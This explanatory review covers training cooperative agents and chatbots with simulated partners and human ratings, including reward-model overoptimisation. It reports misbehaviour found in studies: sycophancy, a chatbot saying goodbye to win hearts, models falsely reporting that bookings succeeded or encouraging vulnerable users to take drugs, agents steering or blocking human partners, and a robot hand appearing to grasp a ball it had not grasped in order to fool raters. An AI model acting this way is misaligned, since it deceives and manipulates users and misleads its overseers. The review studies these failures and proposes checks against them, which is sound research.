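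Ordinary training rewards each reply on its own, which discourages clarifying questions because they don't solve the task immediately. CollabLLM instead simulates how the conversation might continue after a reply and rewards the reply based on the outcome. The reward combines how well the finished work meets the user's goal, a penalty for long conversations, and a judge's rating of the interaction. For example, a question about which tokeniser to use is rewarded if it leads to correct code two turns later.

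GPT-4o-mini played the user, who was the agent's partner, following a prompt and a goal. Another language model acted as the judge. Wu, Galley and colleagues present the lack of human annotation as an advantage because it lets developers produce as much training data as they like.

People took part only in the final test, in which each of 201 online workers wrote a document with one of three assistants, without knowing which. The assistants were CollabLLM, the original model, and the original model with an instruction to ask questions. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. People also spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the instructed model, and one worker complained that the instructed model asked the same questions over and over. Training therefore did more than the instruction did. The result supports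 training with a simulated partner, but the training used no human ratings.

In a later experiment, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulated partner matters. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, they trained versions of the same small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else fixed. Two language models scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the average was the reward.

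The simplest simulated user was a language model told to role-play a person. The most realistic was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots, which is behavioural cloning applied to conversation. In one study, 283 people compared the resulting assistants. Three other language models also judged the assistants on 1,024 tasks from real conversations. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original one.

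| Simulated user during training | Wins according to people | Wins on recorded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 51% | 55% |
| Role-playing model with real opening messages | not tested | 60% |
| Role-playing model with assigned personalities | not tested | 61% |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 58% | 68% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing model learned to earn higher scores from the judges during training, but people liked it no better than the original. The same judges and training algorithm produced a real improvement once the simulated user behaved more like a person. Similarly, if a test of human ratings uses an unrealistic partner model, an agent trained on good ratings may show no benefit with people, and the ratings will wrongly look useless.

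Larger role-playing models did not help, but a larger model trained on real messages raised the figure on recorded tasks from 68% to 75%. The advantage of the realistic user was greatest for creative writing and was not statistically significant for mathematics and coding. This is as one would expect, because a good story depends on what the user had in mind, unlike the answer to a sum.

CollabLLM did improve people's experience, even though its simulated users were role-playing models. It used a larger assistant, different tasks and a reward that included a check of the finished work, and any of these may explain the different result. The check is a likely reason because an assistant cannot produce working code just by adapting to an unusually agreeable user.

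### Highly rated agents trained without ratings

Several recent agents trained purely for points get good ratings, so training on ratings is not the only way to produce agents that people like.

*CooT* uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to adapt to a partner's habits. Its training data come from 36 pairs of simulated agents in Overcooked. One agent in each pair has private preferences, as in hidden-utility self-play, and the other has learned the best response to it. Given several episodes of a pair's play, the transformer learns to predict the best-response agent's next action. With a new partner, it starts with no history and adds each episode as they play, keeping the last five.

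In one study, 36 people each played eight consecutive rounds in Coordination Ring with each of four agents. The second agent in the table had trained with a deliberately varied population. The third imitated the same best-response agents as CooT, but had no access to earlier episodes.

| Agent | Average team score | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | People who chose it as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
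| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| Trained with a varied population | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Imitation of best responses | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

CooT came first on every measure, although its training used neither ratings nor recordings of people. But with simulated partners in the same kitchen, the hidden-utility agent had scored slightly higher than CooT.

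The lower rows still give a reason to collect ratings. The imitating agent scored almost as many points as the one trained with a varied population, but people rated it 1.4 points lower for collaboration. The imitating agent also earned about ten points more than the hidden-utility agent but got lower ratings for both collaboration and adaptivity, so ranking these two by score would reverse their order in people's ratings. This reversal is only suggestive, because the study is small and equally many people chose each of the two as the best.

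A larger study found a stronger preference for an agent trained without ratings. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built PIP, an agent for a kitchen where two players make burritos. Each player sees only the seven-by-seven area around them, so the partner often disappears from view. PIP estimates where the hidden partner is and what they will probably do next.

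The agent practised with partners from a generative model, as in GAMMA, and that model learned from games between 24 simulated agents. During training, the agent earned rewards for deliveries and for useful intermediate steps, and the researchers reduced the rewards for those steps towards zero.

In the test, 66 people each played a two-minute game with PIP, GAMMA and GOAT, a method related to GAMMA that looks for generated partners with whom the agent does badly. The three games were in random order, and players did not know which agent was which. They rated each agent on seven-point scales and ranked all three at the end.

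| | PIP | GAMMA | GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team score | 476.0 | 355.7 | 370.4 |
| People who ranked it first | 48 | 10 | 8 |
| Predictability rating | 4.83 | 3.33 | 3.11 |
| Overall rating | 5.27 | 3.45 | 3.18 |

Most participants (72.7%) preferred PIP, and it received the highest average rating in all six survey categories. Its team score was about 30% higher than the others'. People had already shown in Overcooked and Hanabi that they notice when one agent is much worse at the task, so much of this preference may reflect better play. GAMMA and GOAT had similar scores, and participants rated the lower-scoring one slightly higher. Each person played with each agent for only two minutes, so the ratings are first impressions and would not reflect a habit that becomes annoying after an hour.

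A hand-written reward can also include a guess at what people want. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to help a person with a NASA simulation that involves tracking a target, watching gauges, managing fuel and answering radio calls. The agent could take over one job at a time. The researchers wrote three possible rewards and used recordings of nine earlier participants to test which best separated a good policy from a random one. The reward they chose penalised the agent for leaving the person idle and for taking over jobs.

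Nineteen people then used the simulation and gave the main version of the trained agent an average trust rating of 3.54 out of 5, compared with 3.04 for an agent that followed fixed rules. Teams with the trained agent responded to the gauges faster but failed at fuel management about twice as often (10.2% versus 5.4%). A version that kept learning during the session received 3.20, so adapting to the individual did not necessarily increase trust.

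The players in *Honor of Kings* likewise preferred an agent that had learned from a reward for their personal goals, although it was not trained on ratings. Together, these results show that an agent can be well liked without training on ratings, though ratings might still improve it. PIP's overall rating of 5.27 out of 7 leaves room for improvement, and points alone may not reveal what the remaining complaints are about.

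### The missing comparison

None of the experiments described so far trained the same agent with the same partner model both with and without human ratings. The Playhouse team used both ratings and a cloned partner, but had no version of the agent without the ratings. Suh and colleagues kept the judgements fixed and changed the partner. Bhambri and colleagues removed the partner's moves but kept the judgements, which came from a program. Direct evidence for the combined method is therefore missing, whatever the results for its separate parts suggest.

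In the combined procedure, $\lambda$ sets how many task points one rating unit is worth. To test whether ratings help, researchers could train one agent with $\lambda=0$ and another with a positive $\lambda$, using the same partner model, starting weights and amount of practice. People would then play with both without knowing which is which. Because the agent already learns to cook from the task reward, this experiment might need far fewer ratings than the Playhouse study, where the agent had to learn everything beyond imitation from ratings.

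Its result could be hard to interpret unless the researchers decided in advance what counts as better cooperation. In the toy kitchen with a partner who always collects, the agent with $\lambda=0$ takes every soup, earns the team 100 points and gets a rating of 2.0. With $\lambda=10$, it passes the soups, earns 80 points and gets a rating of 4.5. Training on ratings would have lowered the team's score but raised the agent's rating, and whether it helped overall would depend on how much the partner values delivering.

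Two further agents would make the experiment more informative. One would follow a simple rule based on what people say they dislike, as did the considerate agent in the study by Mayer and colleagues, which left people's targets alone. If it did as well as the agent trained on ratings, a few interviews could replace the reward model. The other would learn from the same ratings but practise with a less realistic partner model. If only the agent with the realistic partner improved, the developer would know that the ratings were good enough and that any further volunteer time should be spent playing rather than rating.

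## Testing a trained agent and recognising when it has exploited the ratings

Whether ratings help may depend on how well the agent can predict its partner, so a test to settle this needs to compare four agents: one with neither a partner model nor ratings, one with only ratings, one with only a partner model, and one with both. The agents without a partner model train by self-play.

The toy kitchen shows why all four are necessary. As before, $\lambda$ is 10, the predicted ratings are 4.5 for passing and 2.0 for taking, and real partners collect 60% of the soups passed to them. In self-play, the agent's copy collects every soup passed to it.

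| Agent | What it learns to do | Team score with real partners |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Take the soups | 100 |
| Ratings only | Pass the soups | 56 |
| Partner model only | Take the soups | 100 |
| Both | Take the soups | 100 |

Adding ratings lowers the team's score by 44 points if the agent has no partner model, but makes no difference if it has one. If partners collected 95% of the soups instead, the agent with both ratings and a partner model would pass them too, and the team would earn 77 points in a way that people rate more highly.

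The comparison is fair only if every agent gets the same amount of people's time. If the agent with only a partner model learns from 20 hours of recorded play, the agent that also learns from ratings should get 20 hours split between play and ratings. For the agent that uses neither, the 20 hours can go towards choosing among several trained versions. When people rate games they have just played, the ratings take only a few extra minutes, so the split should count only those minutes as rating time.

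New people then play with the agents in random order without knowing which is which. Researchers should measure the team score, ask people which agent they prefer, and offer them another round that they can choose to play alone, as McKee and colleagues did. A workload questionnaire can show that a good score came from the person working around the agent.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose each person plays with two agents and chooses one. If a share $p$ of all people prefer the agent trained on ratings, the number of people needed is about

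$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a preference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a 60:40 preference takes about 194 choices, and a 70:30 preference about 47. Each choice has to come from a different person, because ten choices by one person mostly repeat the same opinion. With 36 people, as in the CooT study, researchers could reliably detect only a preference of about 73:27 or stronger.

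Testing whether ratings help more with a partner model than without one takes a larger study than comparing two agents. If a separate group of people scores each agent, the test needs about twice as many people per agent to reach the same precision.

Spontaneous reactions are much less efficient than a required choice. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one reply in a thousand. With a million prompts for each version of the chatbot, a 9.7% increase in hearts was only moderately significant (p = 0.034). Even that calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many.

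### Why a proxy human cannot replace people

A proxy human costs almost nothing to run, so developers are tempted to use it to choose the best agent. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) tested four agents with a proxy and with people in two Overcooked kitchens. Their main study had 31 participants. The table shows average task rewards.

| Agent | Counter Circuit, proxy | Counter Circuit, people | Forced Coordination, proxy | Forced Coordination, people |
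|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility self-play | 160 | 41 | 180 | 61 |
| MEP (varied population) | 140 | 50 | 180 | 44 |
| COLE (another population method) | 100 | 76 | 200 | 57 |
| Fictitious co-play | 100 | 23 | 120 | 35 |

In Counter Circuit, the agent that did best with the proxy came third with people, and COLE went from a tie for last place to first. The study is too small to establish the exact ranking with people, but every agent scored much lower with people than with the proxy.

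A proxy also has no opinion of the agent and usually doesn't adapt to it. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated partners that adapt to different agents, then trained an agent with them. In a study with 25 people, the resulting agent succeeded more often than earlier agents, and people found it more responsive. Adaptive partners may therefore make better proxies for early testing, but they still cannot report that an agent is tiring to work with.

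Tests with people miss rare problems. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) found that people's play varied too much to measure robustness without a very large sample, so they wrote short tests with one clearly correct response. In one test, the partner stops moving and holds up the work, so the agent has to take over. None of their agents trained by deep reinforcement learning passed more than 65% of the tests. Starting practice from more varied situations improved the test results but lowered the average reward, so the change would have looked harmful judged by average reward alone. These tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include.

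### High scores without relying on each other

A good team score does not show that the agent and its partner worked together. Biswas and Palod's team measured interdependence, which is how often one player's action made the other's next step possible. For example, the agent puts an onion on the counter and the person picks it up. The handover counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the players don't just pass it back and forth.

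When agents played with human partners in Forced Coordination, task reward and constructive handovers were strongly correlated (0.81). In Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, the correlation was only 0.19. COLE earned 76 points there with fewer than two constructive handovers on average.

The strong correlation in Forced Coordination is partly due to the layout, which requires handovers for every soup. The Counter Circuit result is more informative. People often put objects where the agent could have used them, but the agents left 70% to 98% of these offers unused, compared with 37% to 41% in Forced Coordination. Some of these objects may not have been offers, since people may simply have wanted to put them down, and ignoring an offer can be the faster plan. But the agents also ignored at least three quarters of the onions that a scripted partner, following a fixed cooperative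 strategy, put on the counter for them.

The researchers then added 0.3 times the number of constructive handovers to the training reward of three agents. The agents made more handovers and scored about as well as before. No one tested these agents with people, so it is unknown whether partners would welcome the extra handovers. In the toy kitchen, a partner who cares only about points would prefer an agent that never hands anything over.

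### Predicted ratings rise while fresh ratings fall

An agent trained on ratings learns whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour that the model scores highly by mistake. The clearest sign of this is that the reward model's predicted ratings keep rising while new ratings from people fall.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect in language models, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. As training moved a model further from its starting point, the score from a smaller reward model kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

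How far training can safely go depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the true improvement:

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among possible answers, $M$ is the number of comparisons people have made, and $p$ is the share of answers that suit a given request. $K$ measures how far the trained policy has moved from the original. If the trained policy always does what the original did once in 200 attempts, $K$ is $\ln 200\approx5.3$.

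With 1,000 comparisons and $p=0.1$, the logarithm in the formula is also about 5.3, and the gain cannot exceed $3.3\sigma$. Training the policy to be more selective than one in 200 cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to $3.9\sigma$. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, all made by a large reward model. It assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, which is not true of successive moves in a kitchen, so a developer should not use it to set an exact stopping point for a cooking agent.

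Meta encountered the problem in a product with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chat. A reward model compared each version's replies with those of the previous one. It rated version 12's replies higher 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But in a live test, engagement depth, a measure of how much people used the chatbot, fell by 2.9%. An earlier warning sign was that a reward model trained on different conversations rated the new version higher only 43.7% of the time.

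The team now treats a large gap between the two models as a warning and keeps the predicted win rate below 65%. Engagement recovered in the next three versions. However, one failure is little evidence for an exact threshold, and 65% on Meta's scale has no obvious equivalent for a cooking agent. More engagement also doesn't necessarily mean users are better off.

Testing the reward model on fresh ratings can reveal the problem before the agent reaches the public. One of Meta's reward models, trained on data up to September 2024, correctly predicted 61% of the choices in that month's batch from raters who chatted with the chat model themselves. For the October and November batches, it was right only 50% of the time, no better than chance. The chat model and the rating instructions had both changed over time, so the drop doesn't show that people's tastes had changed.

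Another safeguard is to average several reward models, so that a mistake by one has less effect. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites experiments in which all the models shared some errors, even when they had been pretrained separately. If all the raters watched from the same camera angle, every reward model will fail to account for whatever that angle hid.

Refitting the reward model on ratings of the new agent corrects some of the model's errors. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), overoptimisation usually shrank with each round, but so did the improvement in performance. Models that continued training from an earlier version often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Restarting from the original model was more reliable, though it limited how far training could go. The developer of a cooking agent should therefore keep a copy of the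 agent from before any training on ratings.

### The agent pleases people without helping them

Fresh ratings can also rise while the agent becomes less useful. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of a chatbot's replies would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on this reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

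| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A chatbot trained on users' heart reactions learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Comparing predicted ratings with new ones would not have caught this, because users did give more hearts. The problem showed up as a drop in a separate measure of helpfulness.

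Lowering the weight reduced the damage but did not remove it. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. This requires a good measure of help. In a kitchen, counting soups provides such a measure, but it misses the wishes that ratings are meant to add.

The same weakness affected a much more widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The post doesn't report separate tests of each change, so these ratings may not have been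 the main cause.

OpenAI's tests before release are especially relevant to the comparison of four agents, because a developer relying only on new people's preferences would have approved the wrong model. A small group of users tried the new model and responded favourably, and most of the automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it within days.

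OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and allowing concerns about behaviour to block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned an optional trial phase before some releases. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. For a cooking agent, researchers could ask users to rate it again after a week. But waiting makes each rating more expensive and harder to connect to a particular action. Tests for sycophancy also cannot detect other problems that nobody anticipated.

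An average can also hide harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket but could not see that the booking system had failed. They gave bad ratings when the model reported the error, and it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, the model advised people tempted by harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them gave good ratings for encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

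If a group makes up about 2% of the population, a study with 47 participants has a 39% chance of including nobody from it. With 194 participants, that chance falls to 2%, but the expected four people would barely change the average. Researchers therefore need to read the worst episodes and compare results for different kinds of partner, such as beginners and experts.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies during training. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did raise scores on standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better overall, but in the booking task the trained model switched from lying to talking users out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to catch. The study shows what this kind of training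 can produce, but its users were simulated and its models were small by current standards, so it does not establish how often this happens with real users.

### The agent steers its partner

An agent can also raise its reward by changing what its partner does. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) studied this in Overcooked, using an agent that learned only from recordings of people playing together. In one test, a soup was worth twice as much if the human delivered it, but the human didn't know this. The agent learned to put a plate near its partner, who then often stopped what they were doing and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had passed a plate this way, but some people had put plates down and others had picked up nearby plates. According to Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative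 cooking game*, the agent averaged 220 points, about 50% more than the best alternative.

In another test, tomato soup was worth more, and an agent that tracked its partner's strategy blocked the onions until the person went for tomatoes. To check whether influence explained the agent's high score, Hong and colleagues paired it with a scripted partner that always chose onions, and its advantage disappeared. They also note that teams scored more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because every game starts with empty pots, so any team needs time to deliver its first soup.

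A developer can use the same check on an agent trained on ratings. If the agent's advantage vanishes with a partner who cannot be influenced, the advantage probably came from changing the partner's behaviour. The influence may still be harmless, since passing a soup also works only if the partner responds. Micah Carroll, one of the creators of Overcooked-AI, told Science News that people might see blocking as coercion, and that people still lack a way to tell a system which kinds of influence they accept. Developers could ask partners which actions they reject and forbid those. But any such list will be incomplete, and the same action, such as putting a plate on the counter, may help a partner or manipulate them.

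These agents earned points by steering people, but an agent trained on ratings could also gain by changing what its partner expects. In the toy kitchen, a partner who wants to deliver may give up after the agent has taken every soup for a week. If that partner's ratings then rise from 2.0 to 3.0, a reward model will count the change as an improvement, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. One way to detect this is to have newcomers rate the agent too. If only experienced partners' ratings have risen, those partners may have lowered their expectations, or they may have learned that the agent's plan is good. The simplest way to find out is to ask them why their ratings changed.

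### Raters judge what they believe happened

A rater can be honest and consistent and still reward the wrong behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses the example of an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. From the raters' viewpoint, a hand in front of the ball sometimes looked as if it was holding the ball, so they rated it well.

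Lang and Forré propose treating such a rating as a judgement of what the rater believed. They describe an episode by its features, such as "grasped the ball", and give each feature $\omega$ a value $R(\omega)$. If $b(\omega)$ is how strongly the rater believes that the feature was present, the rating is

$$\text{rating}=\sum_\omega b(\omega)\,R(\omega)$$

The true value of the episode uses the same $R(\omega)$ but replaces $b(\omega)$ with how strongly each feature was really present.

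Suppose an observer values a soup that the partner collects at 3 and an abandoned soup at −2. The agent leaves a soup on the counter and the partner never collects it, but the observer mistakenly believes the partner did and gives a rating of 3. A standard reward model learns from this rating that abandoning soups is good. A developer who knows what the observer believed can correctly infer from the same rating that collected soups are worth 3.

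Knowing the rater's beliefs is not always enough to determine the values they assign to outcomes. If the rater can never see the counter and always considers both outcomes equally likely, every rating is $0.5\times3+0.5\times(-2)=0.5$. This shows that the two values sum to 1, but 10 and −9, or −2 and 3, fit the ratings as well as 3 and −2 do. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough across episodes to separate all the feature combinations that can occur. Here, a few clips in which the counter is visible would be enough.

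Nobody can write down everything a rater believes. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might be used to approximate those beliefs, but their work is theoretical and does not test this. A simpler check is to have people rate an episode from the usual view, then show them a full replay and ask them to rate it again. If their ratings fall, the agent has been getting credit for things it did not do. The check works only if the replay shows what the raters missed and they can understand it. A replay would show an abandoned soup, but the users in the booking experiment would also have needed to see the failed request to the booking system.
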